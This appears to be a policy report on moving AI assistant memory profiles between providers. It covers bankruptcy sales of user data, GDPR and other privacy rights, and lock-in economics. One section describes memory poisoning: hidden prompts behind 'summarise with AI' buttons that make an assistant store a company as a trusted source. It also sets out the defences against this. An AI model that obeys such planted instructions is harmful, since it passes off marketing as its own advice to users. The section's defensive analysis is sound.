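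Character.ai denies that the deal was a data sale. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says that user information moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is a fair point, because without a buyer the service would probably have closed, and users who had spent two hours a day there would have lost all of these. The price also fits a purchase of the business better than a purchase of data. Even if the buyer wanted only the chats, $24.7 million comes to less than $1.20 for each American account.

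The court could let the chats move so that the service stays open, and still hold the buyer to the old privacy policy or, as Saubestre recommends, require each user to opt in. The company says Smirks and Pangs is committed to high privacy standards, but that commitment would protect users much more if the judge wrote it into the order. By 5 December he had approved neither deal. The hearing was due on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete both sales by the end of the month.

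Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), told Bloomberg Law that bankruptcy lets a company escape all its privacy obligations "free of charge", a remark reprinted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. That overstates it a little, because the objections have already led to the appointment of an ombudsman and the removal of minors' accounts from the deal. However, dozens of states had to intervene to get those protections, and a smaller company's bankruptcy might not draw any states in.

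The genetic-testing company 23andMe was an earlier case than Character.ai. It went bankrupt in March 2025, holding the DNA data of millions of customers. Its sale also had an ombudsman, and a nonprofit led by its founder bought the business and promised to follow the existing privacy policy. Smalley mentions a pending deal in which Google offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data, which it would use to train AI models.

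This is another drawback of keeping a profile with two assistants. Hanna has to consider whether each company will survive as well as whether she trusts it today. Portability also helps if she acts early, because she can take her profile to another service and ask the failing one to delete its copy while the old policy still binds it.

### Companies that plant memories

These outsiders all wanted to read or use what people had told an assistant, but others want to add to it. *Memory poisoning* means planting false or self-serving entries in a user's stored profile. The best evidence of it outside the laboratory comes from findings that Microsoft's security researchers published in February (Microsoft, 2026).

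A 60-day review of links to AI assistants in email traffic found 50 different prompts designed to plant a promotional memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, law and recipes. Most were hidden behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page. Clicking gave the user the summary but also instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The boldest prompts were written to store whole passages of marketing copy.

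Every company was a real business, and one sold security products, so the practice looks more like aggressive marketing than crime. Microsoft compares it to the tricks websites use to rise in search results. But it could do more damage than an ordinary advertisement, which Hanna can recognise as an ad. If her assistant recommends a lender because of an instruction it stored in the spring, the recommendation looks like the assistant's own judgement.

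The figures are counts of attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or how many later answers changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and several tricks that had once worked on Microsoft's own Copilot no longer did. Readers cannot convert the 50 prompts into a rate without knowing how many links the researchers examined. The true number could also be much higher than 50, because a search of email does not cover buttons that people find while browsing.

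In June, Microsoft (2026) described its defences for the business version of Copilot, which were informed by weaknesses that outside security researchers had reported. Filters remove hidden instructions from content before Copilot saves anything. Another check compares each memory Copilot is about to save with what the user was trying to do. A mismatch is a warning sign, such as when the user asks for a summary of an article and Copilot is about to store an opinion about its publisher. Copilot also logs each change to its memory, and the customer's security staff can search the log.

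Hanna, a private user, has no security staff. She can open her memory settings and delete entries she doesn't recognise, as Microsoft advises. But this works only if the planted entry appears there, and ChatGPT's summary may omit it.

### Why an imported profile is untrusted text

A planted entry can move to a new assistant with the rest of a profile. Suppose Hanna once clicked a summary button on the website of Brightwater, an invented mortgage lender, and her old assistant saved "Regards Brightwater as the most reliable source on mortgages". When she asks the assistant to list what it has saved about her, this entry appears next to "vegetarian". She is looking for the entry about March and doesn't notice the one about Brightwater.

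The transfer makes the line more credible. In the old assistant, an investigator might have traced it to a link on the lender's website. The pasted list doesn't show where the line came from, so the new assistant receives Brightwater's claim from Hanna herself, in a box meant for facts about her. Any defence that trusts the user's own words more than web pages would let it through. If her old provider later finds and removes the entry, the copy in the new assistant remains.

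Microsoft recommends that an assistant save a memory only when the user intends it to and the source is recorded. An import by copy and paste does not record the source, and it only partly meets the condition of intent. Hanna intends to import her profile, but clicking "Add to memory" does not mean she vouches for every line.

Moving the whole chat archive may also transfer the conversation in which the entry first appeared, which a careful system could use to detect that Hanna never expressed this opinion. But the archive also contains the original hidden instruction, and a less careful system could follow it again.

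The receiving company should therefore treat an imported profile like an email from a stranger. It should screen the text for hidden instructions before its model acts on any of it, and mark whatever it keeps as imported. It can then recheck an entry before relying on it, since Microsoft warns that a memory that was safe to store may be misleading later. Hanna should also see the entries one at a time before they take effect, starting with any that favour a company or a source.

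Screening alone will block some real preferences and let through some planted ones, because the two often have the same form. "Keep answers short" and "recommend Brightwater first" are both meant to be lasting instructions. A filter that blocked every lasting instruction would remove much of what makes a profile useful, and one that flagged only company names would catch the furniture supplier that Hanna has dealt with for years. She can easily tell the supplier from the lender if the new assistant asks her.

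## Data-protection rights applied to a learned profile

Hanna's ability to inspect, correct or move her profile has so far depended on the tools each company chose to build. If she lives in the European Union, the GDPR also gives her rights that she can enforce even against a company that offers no such tools. She has the right to see the personal data a company holds about her (Article 15), have it corrected (Article 16), have it erased (Article 17), and take some of it elsewhere (Article 20).

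People's rights to see, correct and erase their data cover the conclusions an assistant draws about them, but the official interpretation excludes those conclusions from the right to take data elsewhere. For example, if Hanna's assistant has concluded that she is "anxious about money", she can demand to read that conclusion, but she can't demand that her old provider send it to a new one.

### What Article 20 requires

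Article 20 of the GDPR, the right to data portability, covers personal data that a person has "provided to" a company. The person can receive this data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format and pass it on without hindrance. The right applies only if the company processes the data by automated means, as every AI assistant does, and does so on the basis of the person's consent or a contract with them.

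The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, and Article 20 applies only when that basis is consent or a contract. A company can often choose a different basis, its *legitimate interests*, if these outweigh the person's own interests and rights. Suppose Hanna's provider runs her memory under its contract with her but builds a second profile, for choosing advertisements, on the basis of legitimate interests. Article 20 would apply to the memory but not to the advertising profile. The company chooses the basis first, though a regulator can reject its choice.

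A similar problem arises if Hanna's employer runs the assistant. The *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016, revised 2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU privacy regulators, point out that employees are often not free to refuse consent. Employees can therefore usually port data only if the employer processes it under a contract with them. Hanna would have a much weaker claim to a profile built at work than to one built at home.

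A user can ask for a direct transfer from one company to another "where technically feasible", but neither company has to make its systems compatible with the other's, and the new company may refuse the data. The old provider can normally meet its obligation by giving the user a file within a month, for free.

A company that accepts the data should keep only what its service needs. The Working Party gives the example of a budgeting service that receives somebody's bank transactions and doesn't need to keep all the details once it has labelled them. The same principle gives some legal support to Claude's focus on work. An assistant meant for contract reviews has little reason to store that Hanna is a vegetarian, so discarding the entry may be more lawful, even though it makes the transfer less complete.

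The GDPR's general principles already require the old company to keep the data accurate, but Article 20 adds no specific duty to check the data's quality before sending it. Any mistakes that remain can therefore spread to the new company.

Hanna's chats also contain information about her children, her boss and her colleagues. A transfer under Article 20 must not harm other people's rights, but the Working Party does not accept this as a reason to withhold a whole archive. It puts the main restriction on the new company, which may not use those people's data for its own purposes, such as marketing to them or building profiles of them. Google's terms for Gemini allow training on imported chats, which is hard to reconcile with that restriction. If Hanna once asked for advice about a colleague's divorce and moved that chat to Gemini for her own use, Google could then train a model on it for Google's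 purposes.

### The line between observed and inferred data

The Working Party reads "provided" broadly, to include data people state and data observed about them, such as their searches, their location or the heartbeat measured by a fitness tracker, but not inferred data. Article 20 covers the readings from a smart electricity meter but not a user profile based on them. It doesn't cover credit scores either.

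Hanna can therefore port her messages and the log of replies she stopped midway. She cannot port "anxious about money", which her provider inferred.

7wData's *European Commission, experts uneasy over WP29 data portability interpretation* reports that the Commission wrote to the regulators because it apparently thought even this reading made the right too broad by including data from people's activity. If "provided" meant only what a person knowingly hands over, the log of stopped replies would fall outside the right too. The regulators kept their reading, and their successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed it at its first meeting, according to its page *Guidelines on the right to data portability under Regulation 2016/679, WP242 rev.01*. But guidelines do not bind a court, so a judge could still draw the line elsewhere.

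In *Data Portability Revisited*, Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025) object to the law from the other direction. They argue that portability currently serves mainly the companies that hold data, because people get only partial control over information that stays in corporate silos. They propose that people gather their data in a secure personal space they control. One of the four, Paulius Jurcys, co-founded the personal-data company Prifina, so he has a commercial interest in this proposal. The criticism still applies well to Hanna's profile, because she can port only the part she already knew.

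A company can argue that an inference is its own work and might reveal how its product works. The Working Party gives this argument limited weight for data that Article 20 covers. A general business risk does not justify refusing a request, and a company with trade secrets should supply the data in a form that leaves them out. A profile entry such as "puts family before career" reveals very little about the model that wrote it.

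### Rights that reach an inference

The right of access is wider than the right to data portability in Article 20. It doesn't depend on consent or contract, and the Working Party confirms that people can use it to obtain profile data that Article 20 leaves out. In the Nowak case in 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script were the candidate's personal data. An opinion counts as personal data if it relates to a person, whoever formed it, so an AI assistant's inference that a user is "anxious about money" counts too.

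For text entries, the right of access can give a user much of what the right to portability would. If Hanna asks electronically, her provider must normally send a copy in a common electronic format, which she can paste into Claude. She would mainly lose the chance of a direct transfer between providers.

The gap matters more when the profile consists of tuned weights, which Hanna can't read and a new assistant probably can't run. The GDPR requires companies to provide information in an intelligible form, so a provider that sent her only the weights would struggle to argue that it had complied. An explanation of what the weights do would help her understand the old assistant, but it wouldn't make the new one behave the same way.

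The right of access also covers data that the company does not display, such as details that ChatGPT leaves out of its memory summary. A formal request could therefore return more than the memory page shows, depending on how the company answers.

#### Correcting a judgement

Article 16 is simple to apply to a fact. If Hanna starts eating meat, "vegetarian" becomes inaccurate and the company must correct it. It is harder to apply to an inference about her values, because accuracy depends on what the data is for. In Nowak, the court said a candidate cannot use the right to correction to improve wrong exam answers, since the script is meant to record what the candidate knew at the time.

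A provider could similarly argue that "puts family before career" correctly records what the model concluded from the Rotterdam email. That would be a fair answer if the entry read "inferred from an email about a promotion". But the entry presents the conclusion as a fact about Hanna, and the assistant uses it to advise her, so if it misdescribes her, she has a good case that it is inaccurate. Stating the source would make the entry less misleading and also easier for the provider to defend.

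Article 16 also lets people complete a record by adding a statement. Hanna could explain that she was about to leave the company when she refused the promotion. That would work with her old assistant, which already has that information. With Claude, she would have to reveal the plan she removed from the list, so she would do better to have the inference erased.

#### Erasing an entry

People can require a company to erase their data on several grounds, such as when they withdraw the consent it relied on or when it no longer needs the data for its original purpose. There are exceptions, such as for data the company needs for a legal claim. If Hanna turns memory off and asks her provider to delete the profile, the provider will usually have little reason to refuse.

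As with the memory settings, Hanna should ask the company to erase the mortgage chats as well as the entry, or at least to stop using the chats.

### The five entries against the four rights

The table covers the case where Hanna's provider relies on consent or a contract, she no longer wants it to keep the entry she asks it to erase, and no exception applies.

| Entry | See it (Article 15) | Correct it (Article 16) | Erase it (Article 17) | Port it (Article 20) |
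|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | Yes | Yes, if her diet changes | Yes | Her message: yes. The entry: probably |
| Likes short answers | Yes | Yes, and she is the best judge of it | Yes | The log of stopped replies: yes. The entry: doubtful |
| Anxious about money | Yes | Arguable, but she can add a statement | Yes | Her mortgage questions: yes. The entry: no |
| Plans to resign in March; nobody at work knows | Yes | Yes, if she changes her mind | Yes | Her message: yes. The entry: probably |
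| Puts family before career | Yes | Arguable, but she can add her other reason | Yes | The Rotterdam email: yes. The entry: no |

In every row, Hanna can port the evidence but may not be able to port the sentence the assistant wrote from it, in which case her new provider would have to draw its own conclusions.

### Whether a memory entry is provided or inferred

The "probably" in the last column is disputed because Hanna told her assistant that she was a vegetarian, but a language model wrote the entry.

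A company that wants to withhold the entry can argue from how it was created. The Working Party excludes from Article 20 any personal data that a company creates through "a personalisation or recommendation process", and memory is a personalisation process. On this view, almost every memory entry is inferred, including "vegetarian", and Article 20 covers only the chats.

Hanna can point to what the entry contains instead. A paraphrase adds nothing to what she provided, so it is no more an inference than an address that a company copies from her letter into a database. The Working Party also wants companies to read "provided" broadly and to exclude only the results of later analysis. This is the better argument for entries that restate a user's words, because otherwise a company could take any fact outside the scope of Article 20 by having a model rewrite it.

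Judging portability by an entry's content gives very different results from judging it by how the entry was created. In the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues studied, GPT-4o classed 77% of entries as directly stated or paraphrased. Those entries would be portable under the first test, but hardly any would be under the second. The roughly 4% of entries that followed an explicit request to remember or forget something would have the best claim under either test.

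The entry "likes short answers" is hard to classify even when looking only at its content, because it goes slightly beyond what the log of stopped replies shows, and the guidelines make no exception for small inferences.

Newer products will make the sorting harder. In a continuous summary like ChatGPT's, one sentence can combine something Hanna said with something the model inferred. A company would have to split that sentence to port only the part she provided. The Data Transfer Initiative also finds it unclear where personal data is stored in an AI agent, since the data may be in the memory, the working files or some other part of the software around the model. Because these parts are closely integrated, it expects portability to be technically harder but easier to regulate, since an authority can tell a single company to solve the problem.

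A transfer can change an entry's legal status. The Working Party notes that data a company receives through a portability request can count as "provided by" the person, who may then port it again. The same reasoning should apply to text that Hanna obtains under Article 15 and pastes into Claude. She could not port "anxious about money" from her old provider because it was an inference, but the line she pastes would count as data she provided to Anthropic. If Claude rewrites the line as a new entry, however, it is again disputable whether the paraphrase counts as "provided by" her.

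### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to special categories of data, such as health, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company may use such data only under one of a short list of exceptions. Needing the data to perform a contract is not one of them, so a company will usually need a user's explicit consent before its assistant can remember the user's illness.

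The entry "vegetarian" may or may not be special-category data. It could record a taste, a philosophical belief or a medical need, and the company cannot tell from the word alone which rules apply. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that data can belong to a special category if it reveals sensitive information indirectly. For instance, the name of an official's spouse can reveal the official's sexual orientation.

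The entry "anxious about money" may be less sensitive in law than it looks, because worry about a mortgage is not an illness. An entry that read "shows signs of an anxiety disorder" would be health data, even if the assistant had guessed wrongly.

Explicit consent meets Article 20's consent condition, so a user can port information about an illness they disclosed to the assistant. Information the assistant inferred about an illness requires the same consent, but the right to portability doesn't cover it. The new company also needs its own valid exception to the ban on processing health data. If a diagnosis appears in the middle of a long list, clicking "Add to memory" below the list seems a weak form of explicit consent to store it.

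### Erasing a profile that has moved

Porting data to a new company does not delete it from the old one. The old company can keep its copy for as long as it could have kept it anyway, and the new company becomes responsible for its own copy. The user therefore has two companies to deal with, and the old one is not responsible for the new one's conduct.

Article 19 covers part of this problem. A company that corrects or erases data must tell each recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If Hanna asks, it must also tell her who the recipients are. This rule seems to cover a direct transfer, but it does not fit a copy-and-paste transfer well, because the old company gave the list to Hanna and may not know where she took it.

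Suppose Hanna gets her old provider to erase the planted entry about Brightwater because it is false. If the provider transferred the profile directly, it should notify the new company. If Hanna pasted the profile herself, only she can notify the new company, and she has to remember that the entry was in the list.

When the old company notifies the new one that it has erased an entry, the new company should not automatically delete its copy. A customer who leaves a service may want the old copy erased because the new one has replaced it. The new company needs to know why the old one erased the entry, because it should respond differently if the entry was false than if the customer left.

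### Memory on a device and the cookie rule

Some assistants store memory on the user's phone or computer. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Memory as cookies?*, argue that EU law should treat such memory like a cookie, the small file a website leaves in a browser to recognise a visitor. They give the example of OpenClaw, an AI agent that remembers what it writes to disk.

Zhang and Zhu base their argument on Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, an EU law on electronic communications. It requires consent before anyone stores information on a person's device or reads information already there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person explicitly requested. Regulators have said that the rule covers more than cookies. Zhang and Zhu find that local memory meets all three criteria they test: a memory consists of information, the information is on the user's device, and the assistant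 both stores and retrieves it. Memory also serves much the same purpose as a cookie, since it is used to recognise a person and adapt a service to them.

The exception for requested services may matter more than the comparison. If Hanna switches on a memory feature, storing "likes short answers" is arguably part of the service she asked for. Storing "anxious about money" is harder to justify as strictly necessary, and using it to choose advertisements is harder still. If this is right, the rule would seldom stop an assistant from remembering what a user told it to remember, but it could limit inferences the user never requested.

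Zhang and Zhu themselves see a serious drawback in the cookie rule, which is that companies might respond by moving memory from users' devices to their own servers, although local storage is often better for privacy. The rule adds to the burden on memory kept on a device, while memory on a company's servers generally falls only under the GDPR. Consent banners are also hard to get right. Zhang and Zhu cite research from 2020 that counted 22 legal requirements for a valid one.

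The cookie rule would give Hanna no new right to take her assistant's memory elsewhere. But if the memory file is readable text on her own computer, she can copy it, including the inferences that Article 20 leaves out, without asking anyone.

### Whether the Digital Omnibus has changed these rights

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, including the GDPR and the cookie rule. The member states, acting through the Council, agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has also agreed on a position. On 17 November, an article by Muna Turki listed on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page still described the GDPR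 changes as planned, so the rights in the table have not changed.

A negotiating draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is the clearest evidence of what may change. It would amend fourteen articles of the GDPR, but its explanatory recitals describe no change to the rights to correction, erasure or portability.

The right of access is more exposed, because the Commission wanted companies to be able to refuse, or charge for, requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A provider might have used that argument against Hanna, who wants her profile so she can change assistants. Turki's article discusses a similar worry about workers, such as the Uber drivers who have used access requests to defend their employment rights. The June draft focuses on abusive intent,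 which the company would have to demonstrate. Its examples include a person who makes a request hoping to be refused so they can claim compensation. Someone who plainly wants to move a profile would not fit that description.

The draft would also allow companies to process some sensitive data that ends up in AI systems incidentally, if they try to keep it out and remove what they find. This exception would not cover sensitive data that people give to an assistant while using it, so a company could not rely on it to store Hanna's health details in the assistant's memory.

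Zhang and Zhu hoped to attach a clarification about AI memory to a proposed new GDPR article on cookies, but the Council of the EU dropped that article. The Council instead proposed amending the ePrivacy Directive, with exceptions for functions that a requested service needs, such as remembering a user's language or configuration choices. A profile entry such as "likes short answers" resembles a configuration choice, but a conclusion about the user's character does not.

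The right to portability could still narrow without any change to Article 20. The June draft would confirm that companies may, where appropriate, rely on legitimate interests to develop and deploy AI. They can already try this, but explicit support would make this basis more attractive. If a provider switched the legal basis for its memory feature from contract to legitimate interests, Hanna would lose the right to port even the facts she had typed herself, although she would gain a right to object to the processing.

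### California and South Korea

California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour or attitudes. An inference such as "puts family before career" clearly fits this definition. Europeans have to work out from case law whether such inferences are covered. In 2022 California's attorney general advised that consumers' right to know covers inferences a business generated internally, though the business need not reveal trade secrets such as the method behind them.

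Consumers can also ask a business to correct inaccurate personal information. Deletion is less certain than in Europe, because the Californian right covers information that the business collected *from* the consumer. A business could delete Hanna's chats but keep its conclusions about her, arguing that they came from its own analysis. The rule on machine-readable copies similarly refers to information "obtained from the consumer". Californian law recognises inferences as personal information more plainly than the GDPR does, but it does not clearly give people a right to erase or port them.

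A later amendment helps with profiles that nobody can read. Since 2025, the Act has specified that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that can output it. A company would struggle to claim that Hanna's worry about money stopped being personal information when it moved from a text entry into tuned weights.

South Korea's data-portability scheme, MyData, began in finance, where people could combine records from several banks. A general portability right under the Personal Information Protection Act took effect in March 2025, starting with health care and telecommunications. In 2026 the government extended it to other sectors, mainly to let people receive their own data. A large enough assistant company could now fall within the scheme.

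The Korean conditions closely resemble Article 20's, but the Korean statute itself excludes information that an organisation has generated separately by analysing or processing the data it collected. In Europe that exclusion rests on guidelines, which a court could reject, while in South Korea only the legislature can remove it. The 2026 extension lets people request their data from more companies, but gives them no new claim to an entry like "anxious about money".

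## Lock-in: economic models and the market rules that address it

Under the GDPR, Hanna can take her chats to a new assistant, but perhaps not her old assistant's inferences from them. How much this matters depends partly on whether losing those inferences would stop her from leaving. A *switching cost* is the time, money and lost quality a user bears when changing provider. *Lock-in* means staying with a provider because the switching cost outweighs the benefit of moving to a better one.

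### When switching is worth it

In the simplest model, a user switches from assistant A to assistant B when

T(vB − vA) > c(1 − s)

The left side is the benefit of moving. vA and vB are the monthly values of assistants A and B to the user, net of price, assuming each has a full profile. T is the number of months the user expects to stay with B. On the right side, c is the cost of rebuilding the profile from nothing, and s is the share of c that a transfer saves.

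Suppose Hanna's old assistant is worth €20 a month to her and a rival would be worth €25, or €60 more over a year. Rebuilding her profile would take six hours of explaining and correcting, and she values her time at €15 an hour, so c is €90.

| Share transferred (s) | Cost of leaving | Months before the move pays off | Does she switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €90 | 18 | No |
| One third | €60 | 12 | Undecided |
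| Half | €45 | 9 | Yes |
| 80% | €18 | 3.6 | Yes |

The two sides are equal when s = 1 − T(vB − vA)/c, which here is 1 − 60/90, or one third.

In the model, with no transfer, the old provider's assistant can be up to c/T = €7.50 a month worse than the rival before Hanna leaves. It is only €5 worse now, so the company could raise its monthly price by almost €2.50 and still keep her. If half the profile transfers, the limit falls to €3.75 and the company has to improve the assistant or cut the price to keep her, so portability can benefit even people who never switch.

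Rapid progress in AI can raise or lower the benefit of moving. A new model can make the rival much better, but Hanna may also expect something better still in three months. If T is 3, the benefit of moving is only €15, and she would need to transfer more than five sixths of her profile for the move to be worthwhile.

The experiments on moving memories between models don't give a value for s, because they measured how well a model answered, not how much work the transfer saved the user. Users could save less work than the scores imply if the missing facts are the hardest to explain again, or more if they never need those facts. A wrong entry saves no work and can make the new assistant less valuable to the user, for example if "puts family before career" arrives intact and leads to bad career advice.

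Some costs remain even after a perfect transfer. Hanna has to learn a new interface and reconnect her email and calendar, and she may be attached to the old assistant. If she puts these costs at €70, she stays even when s is 100%. But she doesn't have to switch all at once. The main assistants have free versions, so she could keep the old one for household matters and let the new one learn about her work. The model treats switching as a single decision, so it probably overstates lock-in for people who use several assistants.

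### Whether more context brings more users

Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, argue that lock-in will grow because of a "context flywheel". Each conversation or uploaded file gives an assistant more context, which improves its results. Better results attract more users, who supply more data. If the data stays on the platform where people created it, leaving becomes harder and harder.

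This loop combines two effects that can occur separately. Hanna's chats make the assistant better for Hanna, which makes it harder for her to leave but does nothing to attract her neighbour. To attract the neighbour, the company must use Hanna's chats to improve the assistant for other people, for example by training its models on those chats. Profile portability mainly addresses the first effect. A rival that receives Hanna's profile may be able to personalise its assistant for her as well as the old company did, but it still lacks what that company learned from millions of other people's conversations.

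In the model, the first effect makes c grow with use. If every month adds €7.50 to the cost of rebuilding, then for roughly the first eight months Hanna can gain by switching to a rival that is €5 a month better. After that, she is locked in. But c may grow more slowly over time, because an assistant needs to learn only once that she is a vegetarian. If c levelled off at €50, she could always gain by switching to this rival.

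*The Memory Wars* (Brcic, 2025) predicts the opposite, that a memory's value grows faster than its size. The paper calls this "Network Effect 2.0" and borrows two rules of thumb about networks. Metcalfe's law ties a network's value to the number of possible pairs of members, and Reed's law ties it to the number of possible groups. Hanna's five memory entries form 10 pairs and 26 groups of two or more. Ten entries would form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups.

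Most of those combinations are useless. An assistant learns no more from her diet and her liking for short answers together than it does from each separately. A few combinations matter a great deal, such as her refusal of Rotterdam and her plan to resign, but counting combinations gives an upper limit on value, not an estimate. The shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues looks more like diminishing returns, since extra records improved the rankings only slightly, although they had little room to improve.

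Brcic offers conceptual evidence and some personal experience, including a preference for giving complex tasks to the assistant with the longest history. The paper leaves measuring switching costs to future work and suggests methods, such as timing how long a new assistant takes to match the old one.

Moure and colleagues also describe a kind of lock-in that has little to do with the profile. Google builds Gemini into its office software, and Microsoft builds Copilot into its own. A portable profile doesn't give a rival the same access to Hanna's email and calendar. Moure and colleagues therefore want portable memory, and they also want large platforms to open their data to any assistant a user authorises. They suggest that, if independent memory services don't become widely used, regulators consider treating a provider's requirement that customers use its own memory store as illegal tying,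 which means forcing a customer who wants one product to take another.

### How portability can help the incumbent

Portability also changes what people and companies do before anybody leaves. Lam and Liu (2020), in *Does Data Portability Facilitate Entry?*, modelled a market with an established company and a possible newcomer. Users who know they can take their data later are willing to give the established company more of it now. If the company learns enough from the extra data to improve its service, portability can make it harder for the newcomer to enter.

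Suppose half of Hanna's profile transfers, so leaving costs her €45. Her old assistant has improved because everyone now shares more, and its value to her has risen from €20 a month to €22. The rival is still worth €25 a month, but a year with it now brings only €36 more, so she stays. The improvement leaves her better off than she was with no portability. But the rival has lost a customer it would otherwise have won, and if it gives up, she will have fewer alternatives in a few years. The established company also holds more of her private data, which courts, advertisers or a future buyer might want.

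Portability could also weaken a company's incentive to invest. For example, a company might consider a better memory system that would cost €40 per user and earn an extra €2 a month from each. If users typically stay for two years, the company would earn €48 per user and build the system, but if easy transfers cut the typical stay to 15 months, it would earn only €30 and not build it. A rival might also receive the profiles without having paid to produce them.

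But easy transfers make customers easier to win as well as easier to lose. A company with a small share of the market has far more customers to gain than to lose, so it may invest more. Theory alone can't settle which effect is larger.

One compromise, found in regulators' reading of Article 20, is to make companies hand over raw data but let them keep their own conclusions. Tests by Dash and colleagues suggest that a rival with an assistant's whole chat archive can draw many of the same conclusions at little cost. If so, the compromise does little to protect the company's investment, but Hanna also loses little when the conclusions stay behind.

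### Simulated markets with portable profiles

No experiment has randomly assigned portable assistant profiles to some markets and not others. The closest substitute is simulations of recommender systems, the software that suggests films, books or products. In *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem*, Buhayh, Canel and colleagues (2026) simulated two competing recommenders. One offered everything, and the other only a niche genre: romance films, fantasy and paranormal books, or platform video games.

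The simulated users had tastes drawn from real ratings, and all started with the general recommender. Each received five suggestions a day. Satisfaction measured how closely the suggested genres matched a user's tastes. After every three-day cycle, users could switch if their satisfaction had fallen below a threshold and the other recommender looked better. The simulation ran for ten cycles, with three recommendation methods and five random starting points for each setting.

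The researchers compared four conditions, varying whether a profile was *exclusive* to the service that collected it and whether it was *permanent*, meaning that the service kept it after the user left. The last two columns show the change in satisfaction compared with having only the general recommender. These results are for video games and the Item-KNN method, where the differences were largest.

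| Condition | Profile follows the user? | Old service keeps it? | Niche users | Mainstream users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm-specific | No | Yes | +192.2% | −3.4% |
| Cold start | No | No | +192.2% | −17.5% |
| User ownership | Yes | No | +28.2% | −26.4% |
| Universal profile | Yes | Yes | +22.2% | −12.5% |

Across all the data and methods, niche users gained from having a second recommender in 35 of 36 combinations, while mainstream users usually lost a little. Buhayh and colleagues had expected niche users to do worse when they couldn't take their profiles with them, but those users generally did better. For books, however, the four conditions hardly differed, and with one method for films, niche users did best, by a small margin, when they owned their profiles.

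Whether services kept old profiles had no consistent effect on the users who stayed. Among producers of the films, books and games, niche producers usually gained, except in books, and mainstream producers lost in all but two combinations. Neither group did consistently better under any one portability rule.

The users' results are probably due to noise from portable profiles. Curious mainstream users tried the niche recommender and brought histories full of other genres. Item-KNN treats two items as similar when the same people choose both, so these histories distorted its suggestions for the enthusiasts. In the book data, mainstream and niche readers had similar tastes, so the newcomers' histories distorted the suggestions very little.

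A forerunner by McKinnie and Canel (2025), *Fairness for niche users and providers*, used horror films as the niche. Horror fans' satisfaction roughly doubled, from 0.246 with one recommender to between 0.501 and 0.525 with two. User ownership ranked last of the four conditions, but the differences were so small that McKinnie and Canel wanted repeated runs before drawing a conclusion.

These results apply only partly to assistants. A recommender uses other people's profiles to decide what to show you, whereas an assistant's memory retrieves entries about you alone. If Hanna moves to Claude, her mortgage worries won't appear in a stranger's prompt, though they could have some effect on other users if a company trained its models on imported chats. The mechanism that made portable profiles harmful in the simulation is therefore mostly absent.

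The simulated profile was also a plain list of clicks, which both recommenders could use equally well. It contained no mistaken judgements about anyone's values. Satisfaction depended only on genre, which favours a recommender that sticks to its niche. The simulated companies set no prices and made no investments, so the simulation can't test the economic arguments about incentives.

The benefit of having an alternative at all does seem to carry over. Niche users gained even when their profiles did not move with them, and Buhayh and colleagues conclude that a lack of portability need not be a "deal breaker". They also advise services to be selective about the data they take in. For assistants, another reason to be selective is that an imported profile may contain wrong or planted entries.

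### People who switch anyway

If lock-in were strong, few people would leave an assistant that knew them well. In March 2026, however, the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI) reported that people were choosing assistants for their values rather than their performance, sometimes in sudden reactions to the news. When they decided to leave, companies and internet commenters showed them how to take their data along. DTI gave no figures, so its report doesn't show how many people switched.

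The model can accommodate this. If Hanna reads something about her old provider that disgusts her, its assistant might be worth €10 a month to her instead of €20. A year with the rival would then be worth €180 more to her than a year with the old provider, which is twice the cost of rebuilding her whole profile by hand. People facing switching costs of this size might stay when a rival is only slightly better but still leave after a scandal.

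Moure and colleagues give an example that fits poorly with their thesis. Cursor, an AI code editor, grew from nothing to over $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 18 months, competing against established companies with far more user data. But programmers could adopt Cursor without giving up another assistant, and much of the context it needs is in their code files, which they can open in any editor. The example may therefore show that competition is much easier when users already hold the context.

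Market shares also don't show whether users are locked in. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) from the Autorité de la concurrence, the French competition regulator. The three could hold that share because their users are trapped or because their models are better. Users could also be moving constantly among the three without changing the total.

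The people who switch assistants may be mostly those with little to lose. The ease with which someone with ten old chats can leave isn't evidence that someone with a thousand could do the same. Google has the data to test whether learned profiles discourage switching, because its import tools for Gemini were unavailable in much of Europe when they launched elsewhere. If profiles do hold people back, arrivals from rival assistants should have risen more in countries with the tools, especially among people with long histories.

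### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on *gatekeepers*, very large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Under Article 6(9), a gatekeeper must give users, and any third party they authorise, free and effective portability of the data those users provided or generated through their activity on a service. This includes continuous, real-time access.

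This would help Hanna more than Article 20 of the GDPR does. Her new assistant could collect updates as they happened instead of waiting for a file, and her old provider could not avoid the duty by relying on legitimate interests. It is less clear that she could port "anxious about money", because a model drew that conclusion and her own activity generated only the questions about mortgages behind it.

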